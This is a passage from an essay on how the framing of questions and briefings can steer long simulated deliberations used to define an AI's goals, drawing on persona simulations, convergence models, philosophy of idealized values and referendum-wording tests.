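Designers can vary more than the wording. Across the 24 runs in the table of final results for Shin-Kori, support for finishing the reactors ranges from 18.7 to 53.8 percent. Six runs ended with a majority for finishing them and 18 with a majority against, so somebody free to choose among these set-ups could report either verdict. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) reports a similar problem in simulated surveys. Rerunning part of a published study in 66 defensible ways gave correlations with the human data ranging from 0.23 to 0.84. Cummins warns that without good grounds for such choices, researchers could arrive at essentially any result.

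### Can personas stand in for people?

Christiano's H models one person's brain, whereas an agent in the Shin-Kori simulation is a language model given five facts about a person. As a result, the agents answer more alike than real people do. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol personas an original survey questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of answers 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people matched in the same way. A panel of twelve personas may therefore be closer to twelve copies of one deliberator than to twelve different citizens.

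On eight policy questions, a model with no persona missed the real public's answers by 41 points on average. Adding basic demographic facts reduced the error to 30 points, but a full life story did not reduce it further (31 points). GPT-6-sol was no more accurate than the much older GPT-4.1-mini, although both had their reasoning switched off. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared 391 people with agents given the same starting opinions and answers to personality questions, and also reports that the models had trouble reproducing how the people's opinions changed.

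Personas do better at predicting which way a change of wording will push a group. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated hundreds of human groups from foreign-policy experiments, and the simulated and human effects went in the same direction in five of six comparisons. Loss wording made both the human and the simulated groups more willing to take risks. But the simulation did not identify which kinds of people responded most strongly. A designer who could never run H might use personas to guess how a draft would affect an average group, but the personas would be a poor guide to its effect on H.

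If a company uses language models as the deliberators, these experiments bear directly on the design of its deliberation. They are much weaker evidence about a faithful model of a human. The framing studies with real people are a better guide there. The experiments with language models were also very short. Each Shin-Kori agent spoke three times, for two to four sentences each time, before giving the answer that was counted.

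## Would a long enough deliberation forget how it began?

A value-defining deliberation could last far longer than any of these experiments. People who argued about future generations for a thousand years might find every slant in their briefing and correct for it. If they would then reach the same verdict whichever briefing they started with, the person who wrote it would have little influence over the verdict.

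### The hope of convergence

In an online exchange about indirect normativity, a defender of the approach wanted reflection to continue "long enough that we expect it to have converged adequately". The other participant hoped to infer people's values directly from their behaviour. The defender objected that a real committee has usually not found its best compromise yet, so nobody can infer that compromise from its behaviour without working out how its deliberation would continue. A designer who relies on long reflection needs only a way to predict what will happen as the deliberators reflect, not a theory of their minds.

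A deliberation can converge in two senses. It settles if more thought stops changing its answer, and it forgets its start if different starting points lead to the same answer. A deliberation can settle without forgetting its start, just as raindrops that land a metre apart on either side of a mountain ridge may come to rest in different seas. A designer who runs one deliberation until the answer stops changing has checked that it settles, but not whether another starting point would have led to the same answer.

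Even that is hard to confirm, because an answer that has stood for nine hundred years might still change in the next hundred. Tyndal, in *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities*, quotes the philosopher John Pollock's view that a reasoner never completes all the reasoning that could bear on a decision.

### Early choices that last

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that reflection would lead to the same values however it began. He considers the many ways he could become a fully informed version of himself. Each version eventually learns the same facts, reads the same novels and has the same experiences, but in a different order, and he thinks they might end up with very different values. In ordinary lives, too, early events often influence later ones. Someone falls in love with an admirer of the Stoics, moves to another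 state with her, reads Seneca and makes new friends, and each of these steps affects which books and people they encounter next.

The deliberators may also have to choose their own procedure. Carlsmith mentions a moral parliament, an imagined assembly in which representatives of different moral views bargain and vote. The kind of parliament a person would set up could depend on the weather, his breakfast or the order in which he had read certain books, so even a passing mood could determine the rules for the rest of the deliberation.

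One participant in the 2012 discussion compared building an environment for Christiano's deliberation to taking an untested psychedelic drug, because it might change the deliberator's character. The deliberator might begin by creating an attractive companion, then drift into a life of pleasure and put off the question forever. Another participant thought the job was far too hard for one person, who would have to emulate other people, organize them into a productive society and keep everyone's values steady, including his own.

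Christiano later pointed out a related drawback of his 2012 definition, which he considered minor. The definition relies on hypothetical humans who are very unlike real ones and might reach bad conclusions, or at least different conclusions from ours. In a later scheme, he preferred to consult people as similar as possible to those who will actually live in the future the AI brings about.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, listed several ways such a process could go wrong. The deliberators might choose a "siren world", which looks wonderful to anyone who evaluates it but hides something terrible. Social pressure among them might turn harmful, or the strange environment might warp them in ways nobody can yet predict. Someone replied that the deliberators can think of these dangers too. On this view, they could isolate part of the process and inspect it from outside, so they would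 avoid any failure that people can foresee and fix.

Armstrong was not convinced. He had thought of some of these problems himself, but he did not trust other idealized people to think of them, or to do so before altering themselves. Including many different kinds of people would make somebody more likely to notice a problem, but would also make bad social dynamics more likely. A third participant suggested that the deliberators need to know a critical set of considerations at the start and could work out the rest. If that is right, many briefings would lead to the same outcome as long as they all contained the critical set, though the writer of the briefing would still decide whether it did.

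### Two toy models

Simple arithmetic can show what makes a process forget. Suppose there is a weight for future people on which the company's deliberators would eventually settle, and each step of reflection removes a tenth of the distance between their current answer and that weight. If x₀ is their first answer and c is the settling point, their answer after t steps is

c + 0.9ᵗ × (x₀ − c)

The table uses a settling point of 0.5 and two drafts that lead to very different first answers.

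| Steps | First draft | Rival draft | Share of the original gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.605 | 0.395 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.5% |

After 50 steps the choice of draft hardly matters, even though each step corrects only a little.

The other model is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. A red ball might stand for a statement that future people deserve full weight, and a black ball for a statement that they don't. Each time a participant in the deliberation makes one of these statements, the other participants become slightly more likely to repeat it.

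The expected share of red balls stays equal to the starting share, however many balls are drawn. If the urn starts with two red balls and one black, the next draw has a two-thirds chance of raising the red share to three-quarters and a one-third chance of lowering it to one-half. The average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as the starting share. Each later draw also leaves the expected share unchanged.

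| Balls at the start | Expected final share of red | Chance that red ends with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 black | 1/2 | 50% |
| 2 red, 1 black | 2/3 | 75% |
| 20 red, 10 black | 2/3 | 97% |

The share of red balls in the urn also settles. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so it would appear to have converged. But if the urn were started again from one red ball and one black, the share would probably settle somewhere else, because every final share is equally likely from that start. A rule that ends a deliberation when further thought no longer changes the answer would therefore accept the urn's result as readily as the fading process's.

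One extra red ball at the start raises the chance of a red majority from 50 to 75 percent. Adding it when the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour raises the expected share of red by only half a percentage point. The last row of the table shows that an urn starting with thirty balls ends much more predictably than one starting with three, even if the proportion of red is the same. If deliberation works like this, a long slanted briefing gives its writer more control than a short one with the same slant.

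### Where the new material comes from

With a small change, the urn's starting balls have almost no influence on its long-run share of red. Suppose that each new ball's colour is decided by a coin toss that gives red 60 percent of the time, instead of by a draw from the urn. An urn that starts with two red balls and one black will then approach 60 percent red, and so will an urn that starts with one red and two black. After 1,000 tosses with 600 reds, their shares of red are 60.0 and 59.9 percent. The starting difference fades because the balls already in the urn don't affect the coin toss.

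Parts of a deliberation resemble the coin. The result of a calculation doesn't depend on the briefing, and neither does whether an argument contradicts itself. The deliberators' memories of their own lives also come from outside the briefing, unless the designer wrote them. Checking a claim against things like these reduces the influence of whatever the deliberators read first.

Other parts resemble the urn. People repeat arguments they have heard, and choose their next book because of the last one. If Christiano's H creates companions, he may well pick people whose judgment he trusts because it is like his own, and they will then help him pick the next group. Deliberators who can alter their own minds will use their current values to decide which changes to make. Even if they have an unlimited computer, the briefing may affect which calculations they think are worth running.

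The fading process removes the influence of the start only if every draft has the same settling point. If the rival question moves that point from 0.5 to 0.4, the two drafts will end 0.1 apart, whether they run for fifty steps or fifty thousand. The groups of language models that began with opposite majorities and ended close together were probably moving towards a settling point that came from the model.

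Some of the opening materials continue to apply however long the deliberation lasts. The deliberators may forget the tone of the briefing, but they are still bound by the permitted answers and the default outcome on the last day. If four of the twelve can still block an agreement and prefer the default to a compromise, a thousand years of talk will not weaken their bargaining position unless it changes what they want. The question can also stay in force, although deliberators who find it misleading may choose to answer a better one.

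Fading also gives the last steps more effect on the final answer. If each step adds a small random influence, such as which deliberator speaks first that day, the early influences fade along with the start. In a long run, about 88 percent of the variance in the final answer then comes from the last ten steps. A designer who could watch the deliberation and stop it at any time could wait until it reached an answer he liked.

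### When opinions merge

In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people's different starting beliefs eventually stop mattering if they observe the same evidence and agree about which events have probability zero. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, they will come to assign similar probabilities to every future event. The total variation distance between their predictions, the same quantity that defines sensitivity, shrinks towards zero.

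Suppose two people watch a coin being tossed. One starts as if she had already seen one head and one tail, so she gives heads a probability of 50 percent. The other starts as if he had seen nine heads and one tail, so he gives it 90 percent. After ten tosses with three heads, their estimates are 33 and 60 percent. After a thousand tosses with 300 heads, they are 30.0 and 30.6 percent. Both people add each new observation to the ones they began with, which is the same arithmetic as in the urn, but their opinions cannot affect how the coin lands.

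The condition about probability zero is important. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a one-sided version, in which a learner's forecasts approach the true probabilities as long as she has not ruled out anything that could happen. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that a condition of this kind is essentially necessary. Someone who is completely certain that a coin is fair will give heads 50 percent forever, however the coin lands. If the company's rival draft made the twelve deliberators completely certain that they were at a long retreat, no evidence could convince them that they were in a simulation.

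The theorem is about what people expect to happen, not what they want. Ana and Chloe could agree on how many people will live in the next thousand years and still disagree about how much those people matter. Carlsmith makes a similar point, drawing on David Hume's idea that no one can learn from facts about the world what to want for its own sake. If Hume is right, this holds even for someone who knows every fact.

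Believing in moral facts doesn't remove the difficulty. The theorem covers only future events that the two people will observe. They can come to agree about everything they will observe and still disagree about whether future people matter as much as living ones, if nothing they will observe depends on the answer.

Two runs of a deliberation also don't see the same evidence. People who start from the first draft may spend a century on climate forecasts while those who start from the rival draft study poverty, and the theorem doesn't apply to them unless they eventually share their evidence. The theorem gives good reason to expect slanted beliefs about facts to fade when the deliberators can look things up, but not to expect a slant in what they care about to fade.

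### Can anyone be fully informed?

One might expect deliberators who had learned everything to agree, since they would all have the same information. Moral philosophers have debated a similar idea about well-being. According to full-information theories, what is good for a person is what she would want if she fully understood the lives open to her. In Peter Railton's version, it is what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want. These theories can explain, for instance, why a woman who doesn't know that she and her high school sweetheart are incompatible might gain nothing from marrying him, however much she wants to.

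Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. The informed self has to experience a life to know what it is like from the inside, and each experience changes the person who has the next one. In Sobel's example, someone who has already experienced many possible first kisses can't experience another one as a person who has never kissed anybody would.

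*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate, describes two ways in which an informed self might collect the experiences. It could live the possible lives one after another and remember them all, but its memories would distort each new life. Or it could lose its memory before each life, which would remove the distortion, but its judgments from different lives might contradict one another, and something would have to combine them.

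If memories carry over from one life to the next, whoever sets up the process has to choose the order of the lives. Ten lives can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and none of these is the natural one. Forgetting makes the order irrelevant but requires a rule for combining the judgments. Leake's suggestion of fifty parallel chains, with one more to combine their results, needs a similar rule.

Connie Rosati (1995) raised a different problem, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity means choosing which feelings to develop, whereas choosing between peach and licorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would need to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubted that people would care what such an adviser wanted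 for them. A woman without empathy, for example, may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants for her. Don Loeb (1995) added that learning enough might take several lifetimes, and that judgments might keep changing as more information came in.

These objections have not persuaded everyone. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. The thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* argues that a person's ideals about who to become are already part of what motivates her, so a full-information theory can take them into account. *Against utilitarianism* points out that Sobel's argument assumes an informed self that never makes a mistake. It also describes a reply by Stephen Campbell (2006), who settles for a ranking of lives that is accurate but not perfectly precise.

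A rough ranking of lives may be good enough for a theory of well-being, even if some lives are impossible to compare. But an AI still has to act when the choice is between such lives. If its goal comes from a deliberator whose preference depends on which life she tried first, the order in which she tried them will determine what the AI does.

Even complete information may leave several answers open. Tyndal reports Gerald Gaus's argument that full rationality does not guarantee that different people will converge or that any one person will have a definite answer.

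### The watch and the ice cream

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that people's responses create values should want to improve those responses first. He compared the improvements to maintaining a watch. People replace a watch's flat battery because they want the watch to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were by definition whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could never make it wrong, and people wouldn't have that reason to replace the battery.

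The same puzzle arises in a value-defining deliberation. If the verdict is right by definition, it is still right when it depends on a stray adjective in the starting text, and two drafts that differ only in that adjective can define two different goals, both correct. Anyone who objects to the adjective's influence needs a standard from outside the definition.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, offered a rationale for idealizing, which is that information gives people an accurate understanding of what they are choosing between. If somebody wants an option only because she misunderstands it, then in a sense she wants the option she imagines rather than the real one. Sobel illustrated this with a test to find someone's favourite flavour of ice cream. The testers might have her cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order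 so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can see that these precautions make sense without knowing the right answer beforehand. Enoch was not satisfied and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply justifies correcting some effects of the opening materials. If a briefing makes a future with fewer people sound lonely when it would not be, the deliberators' dislike of that future rests on a mistake. But the reply does not apply when two drafts of the briefing produce deliberators who both understand every option perfectly and still want different things. Carlsmith makes a related complaint about idealization in general. Its defenders usually expect it to correct a person's factual mistakes and also to settle conflicts between her values, but accurate information may not be enough to settle those conflicts.

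A person's own wishes could be another standard. Most people would probably object if they learned that a choice of adjective had decided their deepest values. A designer who wants to respect people's values would then have a reason to reduce the influence of wording, even if no verdict is wrong in itself. But people's wishes about how to reflect can also conflict, and Carlsmith notes that anyone who settles such a conflict by reflecting further must decide how to do that.

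### Does approval at the end prove anything?

After they finish, deliberators could review the whole process, including the opening materials, and say whether they approve of it. Carlsmith argues that this test is far too easy to pass, because people tend to think well of a process that led them to pursue the things they now care about. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist deciding whether to read it knows that he would afterwards regard it as a revelation. Someone brainwashed to care only about paperclips might also believe that he had discovered what really matters.

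Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a less extreme case. A person's fully informed self goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. The converted self would like the actual self to follow him, but she can reasonably refuse even when she knows he would like her to.

The test is weak if deliberators would approve of an unsound process almost as often as a sound one. Say a designer thinks a process is 50 percent likely to be sound, and expects deliberators to approve of a sound process 99 percent of the time and an unsound one 90 percent of the time. If they approve, the probability that the process is sound rises only to 52 percent. If they disapprove, it falls to 9 percent. The test is therefore worth running for the rare occasions when deliberators reject their own process.

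The people deliberating might also hide their doubts. Christiano recognized this danger in his later scheme, where the AI would choose between possible futures partly by how the people in each future would judge that future. People who had become wiser might decide that something in their own past was a mistake, but if they said so, the AI would choose a different history in which they never existed.

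People who change their moral views often feel that they have learned something. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* defends this feeling without assuming that there are moral facts. The writer's past changes of mind did not seem random, because they followed logical arguments and appeals to stable, deeply held intuitions. This is a reasonable ground for trusting reflection more than a coin toss. However, a person who heard the same arguments in a different order and reached different views might truthfully say the same about her own changes of mind.

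Some people think they should bet on convergence anyway. If different ways of reflecting lead to the same values, a person who refuses to defer to those values misses out. If they lead to different values, no result is better than another, so she loses nothing by deferring. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replied that this argument works only for people who don't yet know what they value. Someone with firm convictions can lose them to a process whose result was partly arbitrary, and by her present standards that is a loss.

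Partial convergence can still be useful. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would try to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. Deliberations with different starting points might reach different values but still rule out most of the same disasters. In the company's case, the twelve might give future people some weight after reading nearly any of the drafts, but whether they chose 0.3 or 0.7 might still depend on which one they had read.

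## Can the question be put neutrally, and what reduces the influence?

If different drafts can lead even a very long deliberation to different verdicts, the designer might look for a draft that favours no verdict. Decision theorists have a principle, called extensionality or invariance, that seems to define such a draft. Under this principle, people's preferences and decisions should not depend on how the outcomes are described. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1986 that no theory of how people ought to choose should permit exceptions to it, even though people constantly break it. A neutral question would then be one that gets the same answer as every equivalent question.

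### When two descriptions bring out different reasons

Bermúdez (2022) argues in *Against extensionality* that it can be rational to value the same outcome differently under different descriptions. In one example, from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*, Agamemnon is leading a Greek fleet to Troy when the wind drops, and the only way to get it back is to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Agamemnon faces only two outcomes, one of which he sees in two ways, whereas the cycle among Ana, Ben and Chloe involved three outcomes.

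Bermúdez starts from the idea that people prefer things for reasons. A description makes some reasons vivid and others almost invisible, so someone facing a complicated choice should consider it under several descriptions. If her preferences then conflict, she has still reasoned well, so Bermúdez concludes that they can be rational. This doesn't excuse the usual answers to the disease problem. People there typically fail to notice that the two descriptions match and retract their answers when somebody points it out, whereas Agamemnon already knows that his descriptions match and has nothing to retract.

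A deliberator in the hypothetical company's case might similarly prefer a policy to the status quo when she thinks of it as protecting people who can't speak for themselves, but prefer the status quo when she thinks of the same policy as burdening today's poor for the sake of people who may never exist.

However, Agamemnon still has to act, and learning that both of his rankings are rational doesn't help him choose. An AI that takes its goal from a deliberation also needs a single ranking. If the deliberators can't find one, the description in the question may determine the verdict. The designer chose that description, so she has the same power over the verdict whether or not the deliberators' response to the wording is rational.

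Bermúdez gives an example of how people can sometimes reason from one description to another. Two people are stuck in a car in a snowdrift, and each can either dig or stay inside. One of them, thinking only of himself, would most like the other to dig alone. His second choice is for both to dig, which he prefers to digging alone, partly because it is fairer. But fairness counts just as much against his first choice, so he starts to think about what is best for the pair and ends up preferring that both dig. Deliberators who disagree about future people might find a similar shared value, but Bermúdez doubts that any general method will resolve every such dispute.

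### What "neutral" can mean

We can test whether wording is neutral when an independent fact settles the question. Instructions to a jury are neutral enough if they don't make jurors more likely to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty. We can't test the company's drafts this way, because there is no correct weight to compare the verdict with. We also can't find out what the twelve would have answered without any framing, because they can't answer a question that nobody has put into words, and Bermúdez argues that people always see their options under some description.

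A designer can still treat the answers she knows about equally, for instance by naming both sides of a choice in the question. She can also ask people on each side whether the wording is fair. But a question that fairly presents the choice between giving future people full weight and giving them no weight may be unfair to a third view, that a person's weight should depend on whether they will exist regardless of what the AI does.

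Another possible standard is whether the deliberators themselves would reject an influence, but they may not object to every effect of wording. They might all want to take back an answer that depended on the word "saved". But if they learn that one question made them think about duties and another about costs, some may reply that both matter. A neutral draft can therefore be free of influences that the deliberators would reject, but it can't simply reveal a verdict they had already reached, because on a hard question they may not have reached one.

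### Testing the wording on people

The UK's independent Electoral Commission (2015) assesses proposed referendum questions and tests them on members of the public. In 2015, the government planned to ask, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". The Commission tested this question in five focus groups and 89 interviews, and consulted campaigners, academics and plain-language experts.

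People understood the question, but some thought it was biased because it mentioned only remaining and because "Yes" was the answer for the status quo. The Commission did not consider the question significantly leading, but it worried that people who wanted to leave might not accept a vote to remain as legitimate. It therefore recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and replacing "Yes" and "No" with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". The 2016 ballot used this wording.

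The Commission had mainly tested whether the question seemed fair, rather than whether its wording changed votes. Eighty-nine interviews are far too few to detect a shift of a few percentage points. Pollsters looked for such a shift by giving different versions of the question to random halves of a sample. YouGov's *EU referendum wording* (2015) reports one such test, and Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* compares two others.

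| Pollster | First version | Lead for staying (points) | Second version | Lead for staying (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | "Yes" means stay | 7 | "Yes" means leave | 8 |
| ICM | "Yes" means stay | 18 | Names both options | 10 |
| ComRes | "Yes" means stay | 27 | Names both options | 18 |

If the word "Yes" attracted voters, YouGov's first version should have produced a larger lead for staying, but the lead was a point smaller. ICM and ComRes found that naming both options cut the lead by 8 or 9 points. Sampling error could explain much of the disagreement between the polls. Even with more than 2,300 people per version, YouGov could easily have missed a 4-point difference in the lead, and the other two polls used smaller groups.

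An 8-point change in the lead requires 4 percent of people to switch sides, so the sensitivity is about 0.04. That is far smaller than in the disease problem, but 51.9 percent voted to leave in the referendum, so a switch by 2 percent of voters from leave to remain would have reversed the result.

This doesn't mean the wording decided the referendum. A pollster argues in Chatham House's *The EU Referendum vote will go to whoever offers a safer future* (2015) that wording matters much less after a campaign in which both sides have made their case. Of nine yes/no referendums in the UK and elsewhere, three produced a majority for "Yes" and six for "No", so "Yes" had no consistent advantage. This is weak evidence, because nobody asked the same voters a differently worded question. But the pollster's reasoning is plausible, and simulated deliberators would have far longer than a campaign to make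 up their minds.

Experts also disagreed about which side the new wording favoured. The Guardian's *EU referendum's reworded question welcomed by experts and campaigners* (2015) quotes Matthew Sinclair, an economic consultant, who thought the new wording reinforced the status quo. Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist, worried that "leave" didn't convey how much voters would give up. Matt Qvortrup, who studies referendums, thought the wording made no difference, since leading language makes voters suspicious and more likely to vote no.

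Renwick and Hazell pointed out in *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions* that a question that seems balanced in the polling station may still give one campaign an advantage, because "Leave" works well in a slogan and "Remain" doesn't. Tests on individual readers wouldn't detect this effect. The words of a deliberation's question could similarly become the names of its factions.

Renwick and Hazell also describe how one side dominated the consultation. Many members of the public sent the Commission comments that repeated or echoed the submission from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave. Labour, which wanted to stay, made no official submission. The Commission recognized that the comments were not necessarily representative but said it had considered them seriously. A company that asks for comments on its draft may likewise hear mostly from whoever organizes best.

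In a wording test, the designer still decides which versions to test and what to do with the results. She also learns which words shift opinion, and she could use that knowledge to choose the most slanted version.

### Counterframes

A designer can present several competing descriptions of the question instead of looking for one fair one. Barisione argues that the material must include counterframes, which are different accounts of what the question is about, and not just opposing arguments within one account. If a briefing presents pensions as a problem of cost, proposing a cheaper way to save money is only a counterargument, while a counterframe might present pensions as a promise to people who have already done their share of the work.

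The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault tested competing frames in 2004. In one survey experiment, they asked people whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. Some people read a version of the question that emphasized free speech, some read one that emphasized the risk of violence, and some read one that included both. People who saw only one frame tended to move towards the side it favoured, while those who saw both gave answers that fitted their general political principles more closely.

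This is encouraging for a designer who wants the deliberators' own values to decide, but presenting opposing frames works best for people who already have a principle to fall back on. Most people have some view about free speech before a survey starts, but many have never considered how much weight to give people who don't exist yet. On that question, two frames that cancel each other may leave them with no firm view.

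Dennis Chong and James Druckman's 2007 experiments tested competing frames of unequal strength. They first had people rate the strength of arguments about a plan to manage urban growth and about an extremist group's rally. They then varied which frames other participants saw and how often. A frame's strength mattered more than repetition, and competition changed the influence of framing without eliminating it. A designer could therefore appear fair while favoring one side by pairing a strong frame with a weak one.

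In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing. They found a medium-sized effect on attitudes overall, but a small one in studies where frames competed. This is good evidence that a serious rival frame removes much of a slant. However, the experiments tested short exposures to two or three frames that the researchers chose, and in a deliberation somebody must still choose the frames.

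### Briefings written by opponents

A designer can give up part of that choice by letting opposing sides write the briefing. Each side then has a reason to include what the other omits, and the theory of competing senders explains when that should work. Barisione proposes that organizers contact the widest possible range of groups with a view on the subject and ask each how it would frame the issue. The organizers then identify the fundamental frames among the replies, of which there may be only two or three, and invite speakers to represent each one. The same groups also help write the materials, so that every frame is visible from the start.

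No experiment has compared this procedure with an ordinary briefing. The procedure also leaves the organizers to decide whom to contact, which replies count as different frames and how much space each frame gets. If they treat "duties to future people" and "fairness between generations" as separate frames, the side making both arguments may get two chapters while its opponents get one.

The sides may also be unequal from the start. Chong and Wolinsky-Nahmias studied campaigns over growth and conservation measures in Oregon, New Mexico and Arizona. They argue that two-sided debate can offset framing in theory, but that real campaigns are often unbalanced, and framing can still shift opinion when one side has more money or is better organized. A company could pay for equal staff on both sides of its briefing. But somebody else would still have to write the chapter for people who don't yet exist,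 and whoever appoints that writer influences how well the chapter argues their case.

Opponents may also share an assumption that neither thinks to question. For instance, unions and employers might both assume that retirement should start at a fixed age.

### Deliberators who may rewrite the question

The participants may be best placed to notice a bad question. Barisione suggests that they begin by disputing what the issue is, with help from independent analysts who propose other ways to think about it. A simple first exercise is to ask how else the topic could be framed. The twelve might reject the assumption in the company's rival question and ask instead how to share the world's resources over time.

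A right to rewrite the question needs rules, and those rules are also part of the opening materials. If nine of the twelve must agree to any change, four who like the original question can keep it. The new question must also produce an answer that the AI can use. If the AI's program accepts only a number from 0 to 1, and the twelve decide that the real issue is who should have a veto over dangerous projects, their answer may count as no answer. The default outcome would then take effect, even though they had understood the problem better than the designer.

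Letting deliberators request information is harder. In Christiano's proposal, nobody runs the deliberation, so nobody can receive a request or answer it. If the company runs its simulation, a person could pause it, look up what the twelve want to know and send them the result, but that person could steer them by choosing the sources. If the AI that will optimize the verdict looked up the information instead, its replies would break the seal.

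The designer could avoid live requests by including a very large archive made for another purpose, such as the complete contents of several national libraries on a certain date. She would then be much less able to select individual facts, although the archive would still reflect what people had chosen to write and keep. The deliberators would need an index to use it and would probably start with whatever the index made easiest to find.

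Barisione's argument for letting participants rewrite the question is theoretical. This permission helps only if someone wants to use it, and groups whose members all start with the same slant often keep it.

### A deliberation to choose the question

The company could ask one panel to choose the question for another. But the first panel also needs a question, such as "What should we ask the second panel?", and somebody has to write it. A third panel could choose that question, but it would need a question too, and so on without end.

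The regress may do less harm than it seems to, because each step can dilute the influence of the one before. Suppose that the first panel chooses between the company's two questions, and that the designer's wording of its task changes the probability of choosing the first question from 40 to 60 percent. The second panel gives future people the higher weight 60 percent of the time under the first question and 40 percent under the rival. The overall probability of the higher weight is then

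0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48% with one wording of the task, and

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52% with the other.

The designer's wording now changes the verdict's probability by 4 percentage points instead of 20. With two candidate questions, the sensitivity to the designer's wording is the product of the sensitivities at the two stages, here 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Adding another such panel in front would reduce it to 0.008. The designer could stop after a few panels and have very little influence left through this route.

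The calculation assumes that the first panel chooses between the same two questions the designer would have used. If the panel can write any question, it may write one that practically determines the answer. The second stage could then have a sensitivity close to 1 and would dilute almost nothing. Members of the first panel may also want a particular verdict and choose the question they expect to produce it. The designer's agenda-setting power would then have passed to people who might be more representative than she is, but whom she selected.

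Adding panels to the chain also doesn't reduce a slant in anything all the panels share, which could include the simulated people, the library and the default outcome.

### Running many openings

A designer who can run the deliberation many times can try several openings and combine the results, so she doesn't need to find the right one. Suppose the company writes five versions of its question, and the probabilities of a verdict for the higher weight are 70, 65, 60, 40 and 35 percent. The average is 54 percent.

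The company could run the deliberation once with each of the five wordings and then combine the verdicts. The table shows the results of different ways of combining them, assuming the runs are independent.

| Rule | Higher weight | Lower weight | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the verdict of one run, picked at random | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| Follow the majority of the five | 57.9% | 42.1% | 0% |
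| Accept a verdict only if all five agree | 3.8% | 1.6% | 94.5% |

If the company picks a run at random, each verdict's chance of being chosen is its average probability across the wordings. No single wording decides the result, but the company may end up with a verdict that most of the runs rejected. If the verdicts are numbers, the company can average them instead, but this can produce a compromise that no run recommended. For example, if half the runs give future people full weight and half give them none, the average is half weight, the option Chloe liked least.

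Requiring every wording to support a verdict seems more cautious, because a verdict that passes probably doesn't depend on the wording. But almost nothing passes in this case, so the default outcome takes effect and whoever chose the default holds most of the power. The same would happen if the company required a probability above 50 percent under every wording, since three wordings favour the higher weight and two favour the lower. The rule makes more sense if the default is mild and reversible, such as keeping current policy and asking again later.

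Both methods also depend on which five wordings the company uses.

| Wordings used | Average support for the higher weight |
|---|---|
| 70, 65, 60, 40, 35 | 54% |
| The 70 replaced by another 35 | 47% |
| The 35 replaced by another 70 | 61% |

Changing one wording out of five can therefore move the average from one side of 50 percent to the other. A designer can do this without writing anything outrageous. If the first three wordings are variations on what people owe to the unborn, and the last two are variations on what the living should give up, she could argue for giving the two ideas equal weight, which would make the average 51 percent. She could also add three paraphrases of the 70 percent wording, which would raise the plain average to 60 percent if each of them also got 70 percent. Under the unanimity rule, a designer who liked the default could keep it by adding one strange wording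 that was sure to produce a different result from the others.

Choosing the wordings is another way to set the agenda, but one person's influence over that choice can be limited. If ten independent writers each supply one wording and the company averages the results, no writer can move the average by more than 10 percentage points, even with a wording that changes the probability from 0 to 100 percent. If the company instead requires all ten wordings to produce the same verdict, any one writer can block every verdict.

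Using more wordings also reduces the effect of which ones happen to be chosen. If the five in the example were a random sample of all admissible wordings, the average over all admissible wordings could plausibly lie between about 35 and 73 percent. With a hundred wordings that varied as much, the margin would be about 3 points either way. That margin doesn't account for a slant shared by the whole pool. For example, a hundred paraphrases from one language model may all inherit an assumption from the sentence the designer gave it.

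Whatever the method, the company should commit to the wordings and the rule for combining them before anyone sees a verdict. Otherwise, a designer could run a thousand wordings and then find a plausible reason to average only the five whose verdicts she prefers.

### Which safeguards remove what?

A writer may slant the question or the starting information without noticing, while one who does so deliberately will try to get around any safeguard. The table ranks the safeguards by how much of both kinds of slant they are likely to remove. The order is a judgment, since nobody has tested the safeguards against one another.

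| Safeguard | Accidental slant | Deliberate slant |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over many wordings by independent writers | Removes most of it, except what the writers share | Limits each writer to a small share |
| Briefings by well-matched opponents | Removes much of it | Removes much of it, unless the opponents have a common interest |
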